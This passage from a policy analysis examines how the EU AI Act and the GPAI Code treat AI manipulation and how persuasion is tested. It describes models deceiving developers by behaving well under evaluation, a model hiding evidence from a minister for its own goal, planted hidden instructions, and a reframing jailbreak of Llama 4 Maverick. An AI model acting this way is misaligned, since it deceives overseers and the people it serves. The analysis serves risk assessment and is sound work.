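| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Not a separate condition |
| Intention | Not necessary | Unclear, because of "strategic" |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

The requirement of significant harm makes the ban poorly suited to election manipulation. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which broader harm to society may compound. *Recital 29* of the Act, which explains the ban, also emphasises health and financial interests, although the words "in particular" leave the list open. A voter who chose a candidate because of a lie has been wronged, but usually hasn't suffered an injury or a financial loss. The European Commission's first review of the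 bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that some political disinformation might meet all the conditions, and left much of the subject to further monitoring and guidance. The Code is clearest on this subject, because it names democratic processes and sets no threshold of personal harm.

The Article 5 ban is broader than the Code on intention. The guidelines explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers score such techniques highly. The ban can apply even if neither the company that built the system nor the business using it intended this. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company that built the system has taken suitable precautions. Under the Code, a company could try to argue that unplanned influence isn't "strategic". That argument should fail where training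 rewarded the influence, but it would be harder to make under Article 5.

A company that makes both a model and a chatbot must follow both sets of rules. Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose chatbots should build in safeguards against manipulation before release. The guidelines also confirm that the Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Developers can therefore experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory without breaking the ban.

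About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5. Part of the reason, according to the Commission's review, is that the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still choosing the responsible authorities.

### Process harm, outcome harm and honest persuasion

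Neither text explains exactly what is wrong with manipulation, and the answer affects what a developer should look for. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done to a person's reasoning when someone tries to bypass their ability to deliberate, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It occurs even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person.

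The first idea comes partly from the philosopher Noggle, who describes the result of manipulation as a "faulty mental state". The phrase is useful because it covers more than false beliefs. Someone who panics over an unlikely danger is in a faulty mental state even if she knows how unlikely it is. Noggle also regards manipulation as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it is always wrong in some respect, though other considerations may outweigh this.

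Rational persuasion, by contrast, involves open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the argument holds up when the listener examines it. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which providing more facts increased AI's persuasiveness more than personalisation did. A model that changes many minds is therefore not necessarily manipulative.

King (2026), announcing the DeepMind research in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives a simpler contrast between a model that provides facts to help someone make a good decision about their health and one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision. In both cases the process and the outcome are either both good or both bad, and mixed cases are more difficult. An honest, balanced account of a risky fund may lead an investor to lose her savings, but nobody has manipulated her. The guidelines describe the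 reverse case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban doesn't apply to it because significant harm is unlikely. On a process view, something is still wrong with it unless the users agreed to those techniques.

The Commission's account of lawful persuasion combines tests of process with a test of whose interests are served. The process tests are transparency, respect for autonomy and consent, and they work reasonably well. But the guidelines add that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This is a poor test for politics, because an honest campaigner wants to win and may well ask wealthy voters to accept higher taxes against their financial interests.

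Akbulut and colleagues claim that the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". This is only half true of Article 5, which requires likely harm but also a manipulative technique (the second condition) and impaired decision-making (the third). A chatbot that caused terrible harm through honest advice would not breach the ban on manipulation.

For the Code, the claim is mostly wrong, and the only text Akbulut and colleagues quote to support it is Article 5. "Strategic" describes how and why the influence happens. Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting are methods, and people's inability to detect the influence is also part of the process. "Distortion" is ambiguous, since it can mean either bending someone's judgement or the bent judgement that results. Even the second meaning is not an outcome harm in DeepMind's sense, because it doesn't have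 to leave the person worse off. If lies steer a voter towards the candidate who happens to suit her best, she still has a distorted belief. The only real outcome language is the warning about democracy and fundamental rights, along with the word "harmful" in the title.

The developer considers outcomes later, when it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. DeepMind's concept of outcome harm doesn't fit that step well, because it measures harm by the target's own interests. If someone tricks a minister into signing a bad contract, the harm falls mainly on the public. A developer who follows the Code has to assess both the process and the harm to society, and can't infer either from whether the manipulated person was harmed.

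### False content and deceived developers

Manipulation overlaps with false content, but the Code treats them separately. False content is one of the broad societal risks, and Appendix 1.3 distinguishes a tendency to produce misinformation from a tendency to manipulate or deceive. A model that gives the wrong polling date by mistake produces false content but is not manipulating voters. It can also manipulate them using only accurate statistics, by choosing which ones to present and when.

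Article 5 draws a similar line. According to the guidelines, a system that incidentally presents false information may not count as using deceptive techniques, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The guidelines also expect that the system isn't intended for or deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, so the maker of an official voting assistant can't dismiss every false answer as a harmless hallucination.

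In Article 5 and the Code, "manipulation" concerns people, although in everyday speech an image can also be "manipulated". The Commission concluded that the manipulation ban did not cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The Act therefore needed a separate prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

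A model that deceives its own developers, for instance by behaving well only while it detects a test, poses a different problem. The Code lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, because people may no longer be able to direct, correct or shut down the model. The guidelines, however, give a system that suspends bad behaviour during evaluation as an example of a deceptive technique under Article 5, which the ban may cover if significant harm is likely.

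The Code's division is sensible, but the two entries can overlap. The executives who decide whether to release a frontier model are surely high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that misled them to secure its own release would fit the wording of both. Nothing in the Code prevents a company from assessing the same behaviour under both entries, and it should, because a test for hidden misbehaviour won't show how easily the model can persuade an executive.

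### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot answers voters' questions about the parties using only true statements, but selects the ones that favour one party. Whether this distorts voters' beliefs depends largely on what they think the chatbot is. If it is openly a party's campaign assistant, they expect advocacy and can discount it, as they would with a leaflet. If it poses as a neutral voting guide, they will assume it would have mentioned any serious objection to the party, so the true statements will give them a false picture. The guidelines note a parallel in consumer law, where the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

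The selection is strategic if someone instructed or trained the model to favour the party. DeepMind's experiments included a similar model, which had a covert goal and was told not to invent misinformation. A bias that serves no goal is not strategic, and belongs with the broader risks to democratic processes. The disguised guide also meets the other elements, because it works by persuasion, affects beliefs and votes, and reaches a large population if it is popular. It is therefore harmful manipulation under the Code, while the open campaign assistant is not. Article 5 probably applies to neither, because significant harm to a person would be hard to show.

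The second case is a sales agent that tells a million customers that only two items are left when the warehouse is full. This satisfies every element because the agent lies in order to sell, the lie changes what people buy, and a million customers are a large population. A false sense of urgency or scarcity is also one of DeepMind's eight manipulative cues. If the agent had relied on an out-of-date stock list, its claim would have been a mistake rather than manipulation.

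The definition says the risk "includes" significant enhancement but doesn't make it a condition, so a model's fake countdown can count as manipulation even though any website can display one. A company could argue more convincingly that this makes the risk less severe. If a million customers each spend an unnecessary €20, the total is €20 million, which is serious for consumers but small compared with a stolen election. A developer could reasonably classify the behaviour as manipulation and still judge the risk acceptable.

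Article 5 would probably not apply to this agent. Under the guidelines, the number of victims matters in assessing harm, but the effect on each individual must also be material and significant, and a €20 loss rarely is. The result might change if the agent were selling ruinous loans. EU consumer law is the better remedy for the €20 case because it has no threshold of significant harm.

A companion app is harder to classify. Suppose the app has three million users, and whenever they try to log off, its character tells them it will be lonely. The message changes users' behaviour by keeping them in the conversation, and it may change their beliefs if they come to think that the character suffers. Appealing to guilt is a form of persuasion in the broad sense, and the claim of loneliness is deceptive if the company invented it to keep people online. The message is strategic if the company asked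 for it or if training rewarded longer sessions. It targets a large population because it is aimed at everyone who tries to leave.

This fits the wording of the definition of harmful manipulation. The doubt is about the entry's purpose, because its examples concern democracy and fundamental rights. But nothing in the definition limits manipulation to politics, so a developer would be wrong to treat the app as a public mental health risk instead, which it could then drop if it decided that the risk was not systemic. The developer also can't avoid the question by pointing out that another company built the app. Although the Code concerns models, recital (b) requires signatories to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate them.

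Whether a companion app counts as harmful manipulation under Article 5 depends on how badly it harms users. Under the guidelines, an app is potentially harmful if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result. Apps that are merely appealing and don't lead to unhealthy attachment are exempt. Article 5(1)(b), a related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, could protect children who use these apps. It doesn't cover loneliness as such, although under the guidelines exploiting loneliness may breach Article 5(1)(a). In its review, the Commission promises to monitor companion apps closely, which suggests that it isn't sure the present rules are enough.

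Finally, suppose that a model prepares a minister's briefing on an energy contract and leaves out evidence that the supplier is likely to fail. Misleading one person is enough here because a minister is a high-stakes decision-maker, and the Code covers manipulation of either such people or large populations. If the supplier's agents had planted hidden instructions in the documents the model summarised, the omission would be strategic and would clearly count as manipulation. If the model had simply overlooked a page, the omission would be a reliability failure with grave consequences, but not manipulation.

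The hardest version is the one in which the model left out the evidence without being instructed to, in order to serve a goal of its own. The definition still fits if "enabling" covers a model that acts unprompted. The developer should assess the case as both harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that deceives officials to pursue its own goals is hard to direct. Article 5 could also apply, since it sets no minimum number of victims and the harm may fall on someone other than the person deceived. An authority would have to show a plausible link between the missing evidence and her decision, and between that decision and significant harm, such as households losing their heating in winter.

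## How harmful manipulation is tested

To assess the risk of manipulation, a developer needs to know its model's propensity to manipulate people and its *efficacy*, meaning how well it succeeds. Researchers can measure propensity by reading what the model writes. Measuring efficacy requires people whose beliefs or behaviour might change, which makes it slower and more expensive and limits what experimenters may do.

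### Tests without participants

The easiest method to run is a refusal test. A tester asks the model for something manipulative, such as a phone script that frightens pensioners into moving their savings, and records whether it complies. PersuSafety, one of several benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues reviewed, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects the result.

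A refusal test shows whether a model declines a harmful request, but not how persuasive the model would be if someone got round that safeguard by rewording the request. It also misses requests that look harmless. In the experiments below, models mostly argued for ordinary positions, such as more spending on high-speed rail, and a model that refused to do that would be unable to help honest campaigners.

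Researchers can also count manipulative techniques in transcripts. DeepMind's team chose eight after consulting outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model, the *judge*, labels the techniques in each response. The propensity score is the share of responses that contain at least one technique.

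The reliability of the score depends on the accuracy of the judge. On clear examples labelled by university professors, DeepMind's judge was right about 95 percent of the time. On a harder set of borderline responses, its accuracy against human raters was 57 percent. The team also compared a small sample with expert opinion, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge scored 0.15 and the lay raters scored slightly below zero. The researchers count this in the judge's favour, but 0.15 is very low. It suggests that specialists and a carefully prompted judge often disagree about what counts as, for example, an appeal to guilt. Such counts are therefore more useful for comparing two models with the same judge than for deciding how manipulative either model is.

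A third option is to simulate the target. DeepMind had a language model play this role, sometimes as an expert who challenges every claim and sometimes as a novice who tends to accept advice. This produces far more conversations than a trial with people could, and the researchers could give the tested model more aggressive instructions than would be ethical with real participants. The judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of responses when the instructions called for them, and in 22.3 percent when the model was only given a side to argue for. With real people, the figures were 30.3 and 8.8 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in how simulated and real people converse, though the harsher instructions may also have contributed.

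This simulation design can't measure efficacy. The prompt for each simulated person states how readily it should accept suggestions, so whether it changes its mind depends largely on the prompt.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran the most complete published test of manipulation by a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-work platforms: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

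Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

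- The control group turned over six cards with short arguments that favoured one side.
- A second group chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- A third group chatted with a model that had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

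Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could, for example, sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers counted a belief as *strengthened* if a person who began neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its position. They counted a belief as *flipped* if a person who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of each group with each result, calculated from the paper's counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of the result with those in the card group. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

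| Result | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
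| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The model was far more effective than the cards in finance, moderately more effective on policy, and barely more effective in health. Behaviour changed less than belief, and the differences in donations, requests for an adviser and paid trials were too small to rule out chance.

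Results differed between topics partly because of the control group. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and persuaded people better than the cards on policy or finance, so the model had to be more persuasive to outperform them. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in caution about medical topics. An odds ratio from one topic is therefore a poor guide to the result on another, which King takes as a reason to test each high-stakes area separately.

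Comparing the two chat groups isolates manipulation better than comparing chats with cards, because the chat groups differ mainly in the instruction to manipulate. A chat may persuade people more than cards do by honestly answering their questions. The instruction made a statistically significant difference in only three of the twelve rows: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health.

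In policy conversations, the instruction more than tripled the share of responses with manipulative techniques, from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but did not significantly change any of the four results. This is the main evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. The researchers validated their judge only for policy conversations and counted techniques only there. The health results show that the instruction can sometimes have a large effect, but not whether it made the model use more of these techniques.

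The researchers also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people's surroundings tended to be more successful. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. A model may use guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

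A developer therefore needs both measurements, because relying on a transcript count alone could lead it to flag a model that nags people without influencing them, or to clear one that influences them by other means.

Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. These counts come from the paper's table of results, and its text gives slightly different totals. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action or commit money on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less.

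Because these tests pooled the experimental conditions, a higher rate of donation in India may reflect a greater general willingness to donate rather than greater susceptibility to manipulation. Most of the policies also differed between countries. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, for instance, while Americans discussed work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. The comparison is good evidence that results from one country don't predict results in another, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

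### Large trials of political persuasion

Other researchers have tested persuasion on a much larger scale, without trying to separate manipulation from honest argument. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with several universities to recruit 76,977 British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A three-point effect could mean that everyone moved by three points or that a few people moved a long way, so it doesn't mean that 3 percent of people changed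 sides.

Conversing with a model changed people's views more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The message alone changed views by about 7 points, so most of the effect did not depend on conversation. The table compares the gain from conversation with the other gains the team measured.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
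|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

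A model's size is a poor guide to its persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Testing a model only with a plain instruction will understate how persuasive a determined user could make it. Selecting the best replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Personalised targeting, which the Code names as a means of manipulation, added very little.

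Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found less benefit from conversation. In two American studies, interactive and personally targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results on targeting agree with previous findings. The disagreement about conversation may be smaller than it looks, because detecting a three-point gap requires a large sample.

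The number of checkable claims a model made increased persuasion the most, but many of those claims were false. Across the British trials, fact-checking rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to argue with information. With every persuasive setting at its strongest, the team estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

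The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

Transcript counts can miss false statistics because none of DeepMind's eight techniques covers them as such, although an invented danger would count as an appeal to fear. A model could persuade people with many dubious figures and still get a propensity score close to zero.

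Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, which tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, some bots argued for Donald Trump and others for Kamala Harris. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. In each country, voters moved towards the candidate they liked less. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes in the US moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is more than campaigns usually get from video advertisements.

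Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on the study in a summary by Nature Asia (2025), warned that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to be truthful. If so, two campaigns using the same model might not compete on equal terms.

### Newer models and expert persuaders

The trials above used models from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with skilled people instead of written messages. The team ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

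Compared with a neutral chat, the models moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, still about four points behind. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. On average, it normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

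The AI's advantage again seems to come from the information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". This is directly relevant to the Code, which singles out influence that people can't reasonably detect.

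Belief and behaviour need separate tests. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to AI models about real petitions and could then sign one with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Among eight strategies in the second study, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but produced the fewest signatures, though it still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A developer that tests only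 for changes in opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree, which in an election might mean getting them to vote.

DeepMind's model raised petition signing by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Much of the difference from the British result may come from the comparison group, since DeepMind's controls read arguments for one side while the British controls chatted about an unrelated subject. The Code does not specify what to compare a model with, so two companies could test equally persuasive models and report very different effects because they chose different controls.

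### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British trials, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. PsyPost reported that Lin's team found about a third remained some weeks later.

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants from the expert comparison rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In a separate fundraising experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

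An effect of 1.9 points months after one short conversation is still notable. But a developer that multiplies the immediate effect by the size of the electorate will greatly overestimate the total effect unless the conversations take place just before the vote. None of these trials measured the effect of repeating the conversations every week, which could sustain the effect or weaken it.

### From a score to a systemic risk

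Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro shows how a company can use odds ratios to make a release decision without estimating the risk to society, which odds ratios do not measure. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI baseline, showed no significant increase over earlier models, and stayed below the company's alert threshold. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's "exploratory" danger level for manipulation. Counts of manipulative techniques had little bearing on this decision because Google's framework focuses on outcomes rather than process.

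Comparing a new model with earlier ones misses gradual increases. It also leaves out how many people the new model will reach, which is central to the legal definition of systemic risk.

Risk scenarios are supposed to fill this gap. The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office discusses the Code with the companies that signed it, discussed them at its third meeting on 27 March 2026. CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report by a civil society project, describes scenarios that differ in how people come into contact with the model. People may use a chatbot directly, use an application built on the model, or see widely distributed AI-generated content. They may also encounter the model through an agent that carries out tasks for them, such as booking travel or comparing loans.

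Which evidence matters depends on how the manipulation reaches people. Trials like DeepMind's fit chatbots well. For distributed content, the effect of the written message is the better guide, and DeepMind's researchers state that they did not assess the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns. A single chat with a stranger is weak evidence about a companion app, which might have a different personality and months of conversation history. The main danger from agents may be their choice of which options to present, and an experiment with persuasive chats would not detect that.

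The Taskforce also discussed combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. Such forecasts will be rough for manipulation, because the British trials found that differences in training and instructions mattered more than computing power, which is the easiest factor to predict.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a campaign uses a model to hold one conversation with each of 2,000,000 people. The conversation moves the average opinion by 3 points, a static message would have moved it by 1 point, and one third of the effect lasts. Both opinion shifts are smaller than those in the British trials, and the lasting share is close to what several teams found after a few weeks.

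The calculation is:

extra people moved = people reached × (conversation effect − message effect) ÷ 100 × share that lasts

The extra effect is 2 points, and 2 percent of 2,000,000 is 40,000. One third of that is about 13,300.

The trials measured average movement on a scale. The formula divides total movement by 100, which treats every 100 points as one person going from complete opposition to complete support. The same total could come from two million people who each moved by two points, with hardly any of them voting differently. The estimate of 40,000 is therefore a measure of total movement, expressed as people, and not a forecast of votes. Converting it into votes would require knowing how many people were close to switching.

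The result changes in proportion to reach and persistence:

| People reached | Moved at first | One third lasts | 14 percent lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 560 |
| 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 13,300 | 5,600 |
| 20,000,000 | 400,000 | 133,000 | 56,000 |

Reach is the most uncertain figure, because participants in the trials were paid to take part, whereas most people ignore campaign messages. If the campaign contacts 2,000,000 people and only one in twenty has a real conversation, while the rest read the opening message as they would a leaflet, the extra effect comes from only 100,000 people. The estimate then falls from 40,000 to 2,000, of which fewer than 700 last. At that response rate, a simple message to all 2,000,000 would move far more people (20,000) than the conversations alone would (3,000).

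However, a model could increase the risk even if it were no more persuasive than a person, because campaigns could afford conversations that they would never have paid people to hold. If the campaign paid people £12 an hour, the rate for untrained persuaders in the expert comparison, two million 14-minute conversations would cost about £5.6 million before training or management. A model removes most of that expense.

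Whether 13,300 is a large number depends on the election. If each one were a vote, they would be less than one in two thousand of 30 million votes cast, but they could easily decide a close regional contest. Opponents may also use the same tools and cancel out part of the effect. A developer can't settle these questions in a laboratory, but it can state its assumptions in the Model Report so that the AI Office can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

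### Objections to the trials

Paid participants may respond to AI persuasion differently from ordinary voters. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that people in Lin's experiments had volunteered and knew they were in a study. They also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might make them more guarded or more attentive. Outside the laboratory, people may also distrust whoever is behind a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

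There are good replies to part of this objection. Effects that last for months are unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers. In the expert comparison, AI's advantage appeared in people's first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups. Participants in the 2025 British trials could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, yet they continued for seven on average. The petition signers gave their real names to real organisations. This evidence suggests that the conversations change people's minds. It doesn't show how many people would have such a conversation unpaid, and all three British teams acknowledge that getting people to do so may be the main obstacle to mass persuasion.

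Ethics also limits these tests, because researchers may not cause serious harm to find out whether a model can. DeepMind therefore used invented supplements and small bonuses. Its researchers argue that small individual harms can add up to a large one across society, and that changes in behaviour when stakes are low can indicate the risk. This argument fits the Code better than the ban in Article 5, which has a threshold of significant harm. It works less well for people in a crisis, or for beliefs central to someone's identity. King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test these higher-stakes situations.

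The same limit leaves the half of the Code's definition that covers high-stakes decision-makers almost untested. The participants in these trials were members of the general public, not ministers, judges or central bankers making real decisions. Such people may be harder to persuade because they have advisers and expertise, but they may also be easier to mislead if they are short of time and rely on a model's summary. A developer could run exercises with retired officials and fictional briefings, in which the model has a hidden reason to favour one option. Few people would take part, but a single successful deception could matter more than one changed opinion in an online survey.

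Results from one country may not hold in another, as DeepMind's own data suggest. In other trials the direction of the effect has been consistent, with Lin's team finding that chatbots moved voters in the US, Canada and Poland, but its size is much harder to predict. Of the five countries in the trials described here, only Poland is in the EU. A company assessing the risk to the Union market should at least repeat its tests in several EU languages and on local issues, using the same control condition each time so that the results are comparable.

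Data from real use could answer some of these objections, which is one reason OpenAI prefers to address manipulation by monitoring models after release. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how such data could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Monitoring can show how many people discuss politics with a model and for how long, the weakest part of the worked estimate. But it has no control group, so a company that sees its users' opinions change will struggle to tell whether the model changed them. It also detects harm only after people have been exposed to it.

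## How the broad societal risks can be assessed

Researchers can run a trial to test whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind. The broad societal risks are harder to test because many depend less on what a model writes than on who uses it, for what, and how many other people do the same. A developer has to work out which parts of each risk it can measure in the model and which it can only estimate from how people use it.

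### What a test of the model can show

Appendix 1.1 of the final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists its examples in no particular order, but most cause harm in one of four ways.

| How the harm arises | Examples in the Code | What a test of the model can reveal | What depends on use and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful, hateful or false content | Illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content; child sexual abuse material; non-consensual intimate images | Whether the model produces such content on request, and how often it gets facts wrong | How many people ask, where the content spreads, and who believes it |
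| Unequal treatment | Discrimination | Whether the model treats otherwise identical people differently | Which decisions it informs, whether anyone checks them, and how many organisations use the same model |
| Effects on users | Harm to public mental health | How the model answers someone who is deluded or in crisis | How long people use it, how vulnerable they are, and what it replaces in their lives |
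| Changes to institutions | Harm to democratic processes or economic security; concentration of power | A few contributing behaviours, such as errors about how to vote | Almost everything else |

**Content** is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can ask a model for it and count how often the model complies. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes AILuminate, a set of tests that covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't prepare for them. Many models fail it more than 10 percent of the time.

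A model that refuses a direct request may still comply with the same request in a different setting. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, asked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to create an AI that spreads gender-based propaganda and undermines feminist movements, and it refused. They then presented the request as coming from a consultant advising a government, with invented meeting notes attached, and the model outlined how to build such a system and run it covertly. The scenario's background instructions, which are normally written by the business that builds on a model (the operator), also told the model to work without ethical constraints. The example therefore shows the effect of a permissive operator as much as that of a realistic setting, and both occur in practice.

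The harm from a model's false content can grow even as its error rate falls. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, cites a study of systematic reviews in which GPT-3.5 invented 40 percent of the references it gave and GPT-4 invented 29 percent. But people may be more inclined to act on a better model's mistakes, because they are worded convincingly and come with plausible sources. People may also ask a better model more questions. If a model is wrong in 4 percent of 10 million answers, it gives 400,000 false ones. If its successor is wrong in 2 percent of 100 million answers, it gives 2 million false ones, yet a developer that reports only the error rate will record an improvement.

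**Unequal treatment** can be tested with pairs of inputs. For example, a tester can submit the same CV under a Turkish name and a German name, then compare the rankings over thousands of such pairs. Asking a model directly about stereotypes is less reliable. Research that Hacker and his co-authors review found that some kinds of explicit bias shrink as models improve, while implicit bias, such as associating certain names with certain jobs, seemed to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Results varied widely between models and contexts, so a developer can't assume that a bigger model is fairer or less fair.

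Even a good paired test doesn't measure what happens when many organisations rely on one model. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject a certain kind of applicant half the time. If their decisions are independent, about 3 percent of these applicants are rejected by all five. If all five use the same model and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, half are rejected by all five. The average rate of wrongful rejection is the same in both cases, but in the second many more people can't get a job with any of the employers.

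**Effects on users** develop over weeks or months, so a transcript can show a risky reply but not any resulting harm. Public mental health is the worked example below.

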